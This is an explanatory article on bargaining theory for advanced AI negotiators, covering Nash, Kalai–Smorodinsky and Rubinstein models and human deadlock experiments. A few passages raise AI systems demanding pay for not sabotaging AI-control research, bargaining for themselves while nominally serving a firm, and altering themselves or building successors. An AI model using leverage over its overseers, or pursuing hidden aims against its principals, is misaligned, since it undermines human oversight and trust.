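# Bargaining Between Advanced AI Agents

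## The bargaining problem and the assumption of formally rational AI negotiators

A bargaining problem is a situation in which the parties would all gain from some agreement but prefer different agreements. In a simple example, two agents must divide 100 units of something they both want, and each gets nothing unless they agree on a split. Wage talks, out-of-court settlements and treaties between states all have this structure. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how the parties will or should behave.

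The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which in the example is zero for both. The surplus is the total gain that an agreement creates over no agreement, here 100 units. (If one agent could get 20 units elsewhere by walking away, its side of the disagreement point would be 20 and the surplus only 80.) An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. A split of 50 and 40 is not efficient, because 10 units are left unclaimed. Splits of 50–50, 60–40 and 99–1 are all efficient, so efficiency rules out waste but does not determine who gets what. Suppose one agent holds out for 60 and the other for 55. Their demands add up to more than 100, so both leave with nothing. This failure to agree, even though an agreement better for all parties exists, is called a deadlock.

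Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the formal theory, that any agreement needs everyone's consent, so each party can cause disagreement alone by refusing. His running example is a country negotiating its entry to the European Union. The two sides must settle the tariff that the country will charge on European imports. He assumes that both prefer entry at any tariff to no entry, but they rank the possible tariffs in opposite orders, and either can end the talks.

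The surplus can come from trading different goods, not only from dividing identical units. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the modern theory, describes two men, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Swapping the pen for the book leaves Bill 8 better off and Jack 3. If Bill also gives up his whip and his bat, each worth 2 to either man, Bill gains 4 and Jack gains 7. Both men prefer either swap to no trade, but Bill prefers the first and Jack the second.

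### Bargaining problems and collective-action problems

Much of the discussion of cooperation, among people and machines, concerns a different problem, the collective-action problem. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and lose 2, although both would rather have lost 1.

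These players agree on what cooperation would look like, but neither can be sure that the other will cooperate. A contract enforced by a court would give them that assurance.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they go to different concerts they get nothing. Both joint outings are Pareto-efficient and neither person gains by going alone, so neither is tempted to cheat once they have settled on a concert. But an enforceable contract doesn't help until they have agreed which concert it should specify. The first person can argue for Bach because it produces the larger total, and the second can argue for Stravinsky because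 it treats them equally.

Real disputes often involve both difficulties, and so does a small grid game that Stastny and colleagues built. Some coins pay out only if both players step on them together, and these coins favour one of the two players. A player can take the other coins alone. The pair earns the most in total by always taking the shared coins, so they have to decide whether the disadvantaged player may sometimes take a private coin as compensation, and each has to trust the other not to take too many. The distinction matters for AI because fixing one problem can leave the other untouched. Better enforcement should help a great deal with broken promises, but it is much less obvious that it helps two agents who each think they deserve 60.

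### What formal rationality requires

To ask how ideally rational AI systems would bargain, one has to say what "rational" means, and the literature mostly uses a definition from economics. The agent has preferences over outcomes and over gambles between outcomes, and these preferences satisfy four conditions. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that goes on to attack a popular use of the definition, states them clearly:

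- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

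The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when it can be described as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, where utility is a number measuring how much the agent values an outcome. The scale of that number is arbitrary, as Nash stressed, because multiplying all of Bill's utilities by ten would not change anything Bill would do. So if Bill gains 8 from a swap and Jack gains 3, that does not by itself mean Bill got the better deal.

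The agent also needs beliefs, in the form of probabilities that it revises as evidence comes in. Suppose it values each unit equally and can make only one demand. It is certain that the other side would grant it 40 units, and it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other side would grant it 60. Asking for 60 has an expected value of 42, which is more than the certain 40, so the agent asks for 60. This is rational under the formal definition, even though the agent knowingly accepts a 30 percent risk of ending with nothing.

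With several such agents, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. If one agent demands 60 and the other demands 40, each demand is a best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same pair with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium.

Expected-utility maximisation and equilibrium are separate assumptions. An agent that maximises expected utility does the best it can given its beliefs about the other side. Equilibrium also requires those beliefs to be correct. In a later essay, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines rational agents as expected-utility maximisers and notes that this definition does not put them in equilibrium. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Two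 agents can each have good grounds to expect the other to give way, and both can be wrong. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, DiGiovanni drops both assumptions and considers giving up equilibrium one of the most important first steps towards a good theory of the subject.

Nash's own assumptions were stronger. His bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's tastes, and he thought it reasonable to assume that two such people "would simply agree" to the division his theory selects. Several rival theories select different divisions. Because Nash's framework assumes agreement from the start, it provides no evidence about whether bargainers would deadlock.

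### Would advanced AI systems fit the definition?

The main reason to expect advanced AI negotiators to be formally rational is that inconsistency can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a small fee for each swap to something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to swap to C, then to B, then back to A, ending where it began but three fees poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Similarly, an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept some set of bets that guarantees a loss. A capable system, or a company that depends on one, has a motive to find and fix such inconsistencies, and the motive is stronger if the system negotiates with skilled opponents.

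*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concludes that coherence arguments suggest some pressure on advanced systems to become more consistent, but do not imply that such systems must end up consistent.

*There are no coherence theorems* goes further and denies that the money-pump arguments give much reason to expect expected-utility maximisers at all. The dispute is about whether an agent's preferences must be complete. Suppose an agent cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still cannot when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, since an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. A trader could offer it the album for the egg and dollar, then the egg alone for the album. If the agent accepted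 both trades, it would end up a dollar poorer. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it knows which trades are coming, it can follow this policy without acting against any of its preferences. It then escapes the money pump without being an expected-utility maximiser, since its preferences are still incomplete.

This seems a sound objection to the claim that capable agents *must* be expected-utility maximisers. It matters for bargaining because an agent that cannot rank more computing power against more legal protection has no single utility function to put into a model like Nash's. The objection is much weaker for agents with circular preferences, because the policy works only if the agent's strict preferences are transitive.

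An objection from the opposite direction is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises the function that scores 1 if it twitches exactly as it does. We therefore cannot predict anything about an AI system just from the assumption that it maximises expected utility. To predict how it will bargain, we must also assume that it cares about something recognisable, such as its share of the surplus, and that it keeps caring about it over time.

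Trained systems give reason to doubt this assumption. Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) stress that such a model is not inherently an optimiser and that developers have to train it to act as one. They ran models many times on the same questions and divided the errors into bias, the mistake a model makes consistently, and variance, the inconsistency between runs. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. On the hardest questions, larger models did not have a smaller share of error from variance and may have had a larger one, though that trend was noisy. A counterpart would find it hard to predict a negotiator that behaved this way.

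These results call for caution because the tasks were mostly exam questions and programming problems, and none was a negotiation. The measure is also a share of error, so a model that rarely errs can still score as highly incoherent. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are well behind the current frontier. Tests of whether current models' preferences are consistent have had mixed results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, could fit each model's choices with a single ranking, but Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found cycles that no single ranking explains.

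The assumption of formal rationality is best treated as a limiting case. It excludes temper, fatigue, confusion and wounded pride, which most people would blame first for a failed negotiation. If deadlock disappears without them, more capable AI should mean fewer deadlocks, but if some deadlock remains even between two perfect expected-utility maximisers, making the negotiators smarter will not be enough to remove it.

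### What AI agents would divide, and for whom

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. After such a change AI systems might do a large part of the world's negotiating, and some of it would concern things that hardly anyone negotiates over today. DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading to diplomacy between national AI projects, and lists cases:

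- how to allocate computing power among the parties with a claim to it;
- the terms of legal settlements;
- what AI systems receive for their labour, or for a commitment not to sabotage research on keeping AI under control;
- norms for settling space;
- the contents of the "model spec" of a successor that several parties train together, meaning the document that lays down how the new system should behave.

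Computing power is similar to the 100 units in the example because negotiators can measure it and divide it at almost any point. The goals of a joint successor fit the example less well, and the stakes may be much higher, because a system that pursues those goals for a long time makes the division hard to renegotiate. Clifton warns in the agenda that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of those involved.

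An AI agent may bargain for itself or for a principal (a person, firm or government) that has delegated the negotiation to it. When it bargains for a principal, the surplus that counts is the principal's, so the agent has to know what the principal wants. Current models may not do this well. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

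Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a common theme in economics: a principal often does well to send a delegate who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. This is harder with human delegates, because the principal has to find a person with the right temperament, but a principal could in theory give an AI agent whatever preferences are most useful. If both sides do this, the result may be a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus. In the 100-unit case, two principals who would each have accepted 50 might send agents that regard anything under 60 as worthless, and both would get nothing.

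An AI system that negotiates pay for its own labour has no principal whose interests determine what counts as a good deal. But an AI system that nominally negotiates for a firm may also be bargaining partly for itself. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions and rewards that developers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, which never covers every case, and conclude that nobody can be sure what the system is optimising.

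### How these negotiators may differ from people

Some differences between artificial and human negotiators would hold whatever the agents' goals are. Artificial agents can copy themselves and can exchange and process information almost instantly, while humans talk slowly and know more than they can put into words. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes agents that let their copies inspect one another and report back only the facts needed to reach a bargain. Human delegations could not have their secrets inspected this way.

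Inspection of this kind could also make commitments verifiable. A credible commitment restricts one's own later conduct in a way the other party can verify and rely on. People mostly use courts, deposits and reputations to make such commitments. An AI agent might instead show the other side how it makes its decisions. It might also change itself, by altering its preferences or building a successor, so that it no longer wants to break its word. Two agents could even jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

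These abilities are not certain to arrive in time. Clifton notes that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or redesign themselves, and until then they may be little better than people at proving what they know or what they will do. The abilities may not all favour agreement either, since an agent that can bind itself to a fair split can bind itself just as firmly to an unfair one. Researchers still need to work out whether formally rational agents with these abilities would deadlock less often than people do, deadlock for different reasons, or agree on divisions that nobody expected.

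## What standard theory predicts when both bargainers are rational

Nash assumed that rational bargainers would reach an agreement and tried to work out which one. He listed conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable agreement should meet, and proved that only one agreement meets them all. This method leaves out the offers and refusals of a real negotiation. Economists later added them, and in the best-known model two rational bargainers settle on the first offer. Under slightly different rules, though, the same two bargainers could end up with almost any division, or with nothing.

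### Nash's solution

Nash gives each party a utility of zero if they disagree, and represents every possible agreement by the two parties' utility gains. The parties may also use a lottery to choose between agreements. He then places three conditions on the agreement they reach:

- Efficiency: the agreement is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if the available pairs of gains look the same after the parties swap places, both parties gain the same amount. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
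- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they would choose the same one from any smaller set that still contains it.

Textbooks usually list the arbitrary scale of each party's utility as a fourth axiom.

The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that this agreement gives each party exactly 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually picked (1, 1) and occasionally picked the other agreement would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest product available. We can then enlarge the set of agreements to a square that treats the parties symmetrically and has "gains add up to 2" as its outer edge. In this larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave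 only (1, 1). The original set is smaller and still contains (1, 1), so by the third condition the parties choose it there too.

In the solution to Nash's barter example, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60, compared with 24 if they swap only the pen for the book. If they can also pay each other, and each one's utility rises in proportion to money, the rule gives them equal money profits.

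The result is less obvious when the parties value units differently. Suppose A and B divide 100 units. A's utility is the number of units it gets, x, and B's is the square root of the number it gets, √(100 − x). This makes B risk-averse. B values 25 units for certain as much as an even chance of getting all 100 or nothing, because √25 is half of √100. A would need 50 units to give up the same gamble.

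The Nash solution maximises x√(100 − x). The same x maximises the square of this product, x²(100 − x), which is easier to differentiate. Its derivative is 200x − 3x², which equals zero at x = 200/3. A therefore gets about 66.7 units and B about 33.3.

| A's units | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 353.6 |
| 61.8 | 61.8 | 6.18 | 382.0 |
| 66.7 | 66.7 | 5.77 | 384.9 |
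| 80 | 80 | 4.47 | 357.8 |

At an even split, moving one unit from B to A raises A's utility by 2 per cent and lowers B's by only 1 per cent, so the product of their utilities goes up. The product is largest when A has 66.7 units, where the two percentages are equal at 1.5 per cent. B ends up with half as much as A purely because it is more averse to risk. A risk-neutral AI agent would therefore do better under this rule than a cautious one.

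### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of these axioms, partly because Nash's solution can leave a party worse off after its options improve. Suppose A and B can reach an agreement worth 75 to each of them, or one of them can take everything, which is worth 100 to the taker and nothing to the other. Nash's solution is 75 each, with a product of 5,625. Then an agreement worth 100 to A and 70 to B becomes available. Its product is 7,000, so the solution moves there and B drops from 75 to 70. Yet for any amount A gets, the most B could get is at least as high as before.

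Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity in Nash's four axioms also gives a unique solution. Monotonicity requires that if the most B can get rises or stays the same at every level of utility for A, B must not end up with less, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The solution is the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could gain. In the example, each could gain at most 100, so both get about 76.9. They can do this with a lottery that picks the new agreement about 77 per cent of the time and otherwise gives B everything.

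Now take the 100 units again. A could gain at most 100 and B at most √100 = 10, so the solution has to satisfy

x/100 = √(100 − x)/10.

If s = x/100, this becomes s = √(1 − s), or s² + s − 1 = 0. The positive root is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, so A gets 61.8 units and B gets 38.2.

The two solutions also respond differently to limits on what a party may take. Suppose a regulator forbids A from taking more than 66.7 units. Nash's solution still gives A 66.7, because that division is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A only about 48, because the limit lowers the most A could gain. People can reasonably disagree about whether A's claim should depend on options nobody was going to choose.

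Formal rationality doesn't determine which solution to choose, because an expected-utility maximiser can reject either axiom and still have consistent preferences. Self-interest gives A a reason to favour Nash's solution and B a reason to favour the other. If each insists on its favourite, their demands total 104.9 units.

### Alternating offers

Axioms can describe a sensible agreement without explaining why two self-interested agents would reach it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) therefore derives his solution a second way, from a model of the negotiation itself. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Bargaining and Markets* (1990) presents models from the 1980s that extend this approach by including time explicitly.

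The central model comes from Rubinstein (1982), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. One player proposes a division. The other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. This can continue forever, but players value a share less the later they receive it. A player with discount factor d, where d is between 0 and 1, values a share that arrives one round late at d times what it would be worth now.

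Nash equilibrium alone predicts very little here. The first player could announce that it will always refuse anything below 90 per cent, and the second player's best reply would be to give in. But the first player would not want to carry out this threat. If d is 0.99 and the second player offers 89.5 per cent, the first player does better to accept than to wait a round for 90 per cent, which is worth 89.1 per cent now. Rubinstein therefore requires a perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply at every point the game could reach. This rules out such threats.

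Suppose both players have the same discount factor, and call the proposer's share v. A player that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets v then, which is worth dv now. It will therefore accept dv today. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest:

v = 1 − dv, so v = 1/(1 + d).

With d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6 per cent and the second player gets 47.4 per cent. The second player accepts the first offer because it cannot do better by waiting.

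This derivation assumed that a proposer's share is the same in every round and every equilibrium. To check this, let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any perfect equilibrium and m the smallest. A player that refuses an offer gets at least m as the next proposer, so the current proposer gets at most 1 − dm. The refusing player also gets at most M, so the current proposer can secure at least 1 − dM. Together, these bounds imply that M − m is at most d(M − m). Since d is below 1, M and m are equal, and the solution is unique.

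If the players have different discount factors, d₁ for the first proposer and d₂ for the other, the same reasoning gives the first proposer a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). A more patient player has a higher discount factor and gets a larger share.

The model also turns out to support Nash's axioms. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two reasons for bargainers to settle: they dislike delay, or they fear that the talks will break down. In both cases the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. (With delay, the utilities in Nash's product have to reflect the parties' attitudes to time.)

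The breakdown version is easy to check with A and B. Suppose the talks survive each refusal with probability q, and otherwise both get nothing. Let A propose x units for itself when it is A's turn, and let B propose y units for A when it is B's turn. Each offers just enough for the other to accept, so

y = qx and √(100 − x) = q√(100 − y).

Solving these gives x = 100(1 − q²)/(1 − q³). When A proposes first, it gets 70.1 units if q is 0.9 and 67.0 if q is 0.99. As q approaches 1, A's amount approaches 66.7, which is Nash's answer.

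### Very fast and very patient negotiators

To see what the speed of AI agents does in Rubinstein's model, let each player have a yearly discount rate, r₁ or r₂, and let t be the time between offers in years. When t is small, each discount factor is approximately 1 − rt, and the first proposer's share becomes approximately

r₂t/(r₁t + r₂t) = r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

When offers follow each other quickly, the split depends on the players' discount rates and hardly at all on the time between offers. If the first player discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and the second at 4 per cent, the first gets about 80 per cent of the surplus.

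When offers follow each other quickly, going first therefore gives almost no advantage. With a year between offers, the patient player would get 80.4 units out of 100 by proposing first and 79.6 by proposing second. With a second between offers, the difference is less than a millionth of a unit. Making both agents a hundred times more patient doesn't change the split either, since rates of 0.01 and 0.04 per cent still produce 80–20. An AI agent gains from patience only if it is more patient than its opponent. An agent bargaining for a firm with a loan due on Friday has to be as impatient as the firm.

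The split also depends on whether each round of delay costs a player a fraction of its share or a fixed amount. Rubinstein considers the fixed amount as a second case. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets everything. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost for one round. Suppose two AI agents are dividing 100 units and pay for computing time while they negotiate, one at 1 unit a round and the other at 2. The agent with the lower cost gets all 100 units if it proposes first and 99 if it proposes second. A small saving in running costs would be worth almost the entire surplus, which seems a good reason to distrust this version of the model as a forecast.

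Standard theory also stops predicting a unique split when agents bargain very fast and can't divide the surplus into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, the smallest piece is 0.01 units, they make one offer a second, and both discount at 4 per cent a year. An agent that waits a second for 90 units loses about a ten-millionth of a unit. If it expects to get 90 in the next round, it will therefore refuse 89.99 now, which makes its threat to refuse credible. Its opponent, which expects 10, will likewise refuse 9.99. A 90–10 split is then a perfect equilibrium, and so is a 50–50 or a 10–90 split. Rubinstein's answer is unique because agents lose a little by waiting another round, but here that loss is far smaller than the smallest piece they can divide.

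### Simultaneous demands

A simpler game, the Nash demand game, has no sequence of offers. Both players name a demand at the same time, without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Like the earlier demands of 60 and 40, any pair that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, including 50–50, 73–27 and 99–1. A player that asked for more would get nothing, and one that asked for less would get less. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand all 100. Both get nothing, but neither can do better by changing only its own demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim.

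The players can also choose at random in equilibrium. Suppose each demands 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3. A demand of 40 always succeeds. A demand of 60 succeeds only when the other player demands 40, so its expected value is 2/3 of 60, which is also 40. No other demand does better, so each player is choosing a best reply and has correct beliefs about how the other chooses. They still make incompatible demands one time in nine. In the corresponding equilibrium with demands of 10 and 90, each player demands 10 only one time in nine, and both get nothing 79 per cent of the time. So even two expected-utility maximisers with full information about the game and accurate beliefs about each other can deadlock most of the time.

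Nash proposed a way to narrow down the equilibria of this game. Suppose the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so that larger combined demands are more likely to fail. Each player raises its demand until the percentage it would gain from one more unit equals the percentage by which that unit lowers the chance of success. The chance of success falls by the same percentage whichever player asks for the extra unit, because it depends only on the combined demand. If A asks for x units and B asks for z, one more unit raises A's utility by a fraction 1/x and B's by 1/(2z). These are equal when x = 2z, so A asks for about twice as much as B. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach 66.7 and 33.3, which is Nash's solution again.

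This argument assumes that both players have the same estimate of how the chance of success falls and that each can rely on the other to reason in the same way. It also does not rule out the equilibrium in which both ask for so much that neither can rescue the deal by lowering only its own demand. Nakayama (1988) makes the need for such assumptions explicit in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*. He starts with two expected-utility maximisers, each making one decision based on the probabilities it assigns to the other's choices, and needs three further axioms about how they form those beliefs to derive Nash's solution.

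### What prompt agreement depends on

The prediction that rational agents will settle promptly depends on three assumptions: the agents follow a fixed protocol, they have complete information, and they share expectations about how each will play.

Changing the bargaining protocol can change how the players divide the surplus, even if they still agree promptly. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) adds a step before each round of Rubinstein's model, in which both players can visibly commit to a share for that round at a small cost that rises with the share. As this cost approaches zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the first proposer's share approaches d/(1 + d) and the second player's approaches 1/(1 + d), where d is the discount factor. This reverses the shares in Rubinstein's model, so with d = 0.9 the first proposer gets 47.4% and the second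 player gets 52.6%. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, the players choose how tough to be, and tougher bargaining is more likely to end the talks. A player with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which leads to an exact 50–50 split. In a version where toughness only delays agreement, rational players still split the surplus equally, but they agree late.

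Delay can be worse if the parties affect each other while they bargain. In Rubinstein's model nothing happens between offers, but a union and a firm can strike or lock out, and two AI agents that share a data centre could slow each other's work. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players play a second game in every round that ends without a deal. If the players are patient enough, there can be many perfect equilibria, including some with delay, even though both players are fully rational and have perfect information. Delay can last because a player that tries to settle early may be punished with a switch to another equilibrium that is worse for it than waiting. Patience makes this possible, and Busch and Wen find that greater patience doesn't shorten the delay, because its length depends on the payoffs during disagreement and not on the discount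 factor. However, their model measures delay in rounds, which fast agents might get through quickly.

Complete information matters because a proposer has to know exactly how little the other side will accept. In the example with discount rates of 1 and 4 per cent, the impatient agent might wrongly believe that its opponent's rate is also 4 per cent. It would then expect about 50 units and refuse the patient agent's offer of 20. Neither agent would have reasoned incorrectly, and private information about patience, costs or alternatives could cause many refusals like this. But the randomised equilibria of the demand game and the delays in Busch and Wen's model both occur with complete information, so AI agents that knew everything about each other's preferences could still fail to settle promptly.

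Rubinstein's model also depends on shared expectations, but the requirement of perfect equilibrium makes this harder to see. With d = 0.9, the second player accepts 47.4 per cent because it expects to get only 52.6 per cent if it refuses and makes the next offer. It expects this because it thinks the first player would reject anything less than 47.4 per cent, and the first player would do so only because of what it expects in the round after that. If the second player thinks there is a good chance that the first player will accept 30 per cent next time, it should refuse now. It would still be maximising its expected utility, and its belief may be reasonable given the first player's past behaviour.

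Laboratory tests suggest that real players base their expectations on experience. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* studied a version in which the players had unequal discount factors, and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model in which players adjusted short-sightedly over time predicted fairly well whether an opening proposal would be higher or lower than the previous period's agreement. To explain the size of these differences, the model also had to include a tendency to refuse unfair offers. An AI agent might not share that tendency, but it would need to know whether its opponent did to apply Rubinstein's formula safely.

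## Why human negotiators fail to agree

People sometimes deadlock for reasons that lie in human judgement and motive. They turn down money when an offer seems insulting, overrate their own case, disagree about what counts as fair, and put off agreement until time runs out. Laboratory experiments have isolated each of these causes, so we can ask what would change if the negotiator were an expected-utility maximiser that cared only about its own share. (Deals also fail because one side has information that the other cannot check, as field studies of lost trades confirm, but that can happen to negotiators of any kind.)

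### Refusing unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Every division is a Nash equilibrium, because the responder could threaten to refuse anything less. But perfect equilibrium rules out such threats, as it does in Rubinstein's model. A responder who cared only about money would take even 1 per cent rather than nothing, so the proposer keeps everything or all but the smallest coin.

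Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, using 21 pairs of people and sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that the proposers offered 37 per cent of the sum on average and that seven of them offered half. When experienced players repeated the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

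Later experiments produced similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4 per cent and an average refusal rate of 16.2 per cent. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, but that the acceptance rate falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20 per cent.

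Larger sums make people only slightly less willing to refuse an offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that increasing the average sum by 48 per cent reduces refusals about as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. For a responder offered 30 per cent of $37, roughly the average sum, the larger sum would add over $5 to the offer, while the larger share would add less than 40 cents. People seem to care a great deal about their share relative to the proposer's.

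These refusals can be rational in the formal sense. An agent that dislikes ending up far behind its counterpart can have consistent preferences, and it will refuse a low offer because refusing gives it more utility. A more capable AI agent would therefore stop refusing low offers only if it also cared about nothing but its own share.

Even a selfish proposer has to consider that people may refuse its offer. Offering 40 per cent almost certainly leaves it with 60. Offering 20 per cent is better only if the responder accepts more than three times in four, and human responders accept such offers less often than that. Güth and Kocher find that the most profitable offer to a human is about 40 or 50 per cent. They also describe participants who worked out the textbook solution, made the tiny offer it implies, and usually ended up with nothing. An expected-utility maximiser with accurate beliefs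 about people would avoid this mistake and make offers that look quite fair.

### Self-serving judgements

Two people can both want a fair settlement and still deadlock, because each sees the facts in a way that favours their own side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this bias. The experimenters randomly assigned volunteers to act as plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same case materials, predicted what a judge would award, said what settlement they considered fair, and then tried to settle. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did and considered larger settlements fair.

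In one version, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the materials, compared with 6 per cent when they learned them afterwards. This suggests that people interpret evidence selectively once they know which side they are on. In another version, the experimenters asked participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and the failure rate fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found the same bias among professional negotiators.

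Optimism prevents a settlement when the plaintiff's estimate of the expected award exceeds the defendant's by more than the combined cost of a trial. Suppose a plaintiff is suing for 100 units and a trial would cost each side 10. If both think the plaintiff has a 55 per cent chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to gain 45 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 65, so any payment between 45 and 65 is better for both. Now suppose the plaintiff thinks the chance is 70 per cent and the defendant thinks it is 40 per cent. The plaintiff will not take less than 60 and the defendant will not pay more than 50, so they go to court.

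An ideal expected-utility maximiser would not have this bias. A random assignment to one side carries no information about what the judge will do, so it should not change the agent's prediction. Whether the agent learns its role before or after reading the case should not matter either, because updating on the same evidence in any order gives the same probabilities. Language models learn from human writing and may not meet this standard.

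Two rational agents can still disagree about their chances if they started with different beliefs or saw different evidence. In the lawsuit example, estimates of 70 and 40 per cent would block a settlement whether they came from vanity or careful reasoning.

The bias also affects how much each party gets when they do agree. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, by Kohnz, presents a model in which ultimatum bargaining breaks down because proposers don't understand the bias. A proposer that understood it could offer enough to satisfy the responder's inflated idea of fairness. The responder would then gain from its error and could lose money by correcting it.

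### Two standards of fairness

Some of the strongest evidence on rival ideas of fairness comes from experiments that the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues designed to test Nash's theory. Nash's solution depends on the parties' attitudes to risk, which experimenters cannot observe directly, so they had players divide lottery tickets instead of money. A player with 70 per cent of the tickets had a 70 per cent chance of winning a fixed prize and otherwise won nothing. With only two possible results, attitudes to risk make no difference, and a player's utility is their chance of winning. Nash's solution gives each player half the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

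In Roth and Murnighan's *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), two players negotiated by computer, up to a fixed time limit, over how to divide lottery tickets. Each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. They could divide the tickets equally, or they could equalise their expected winnings at $4 each by giving the $20 player 20 per cent of the tickets and the $5 player 80 per cent. Agreements clustered around 50–50 when the $5 player did not know the other prize, and a second cluster appeared at 20–80 when that player knew both prizes (Roth 1986, *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*).

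The experimenters also varied whether the players knew how much their opponents knew. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the percentage of negotiations that ended without agreement:

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other had learned | Players did not know this |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
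| Both players | 17% | 26% |

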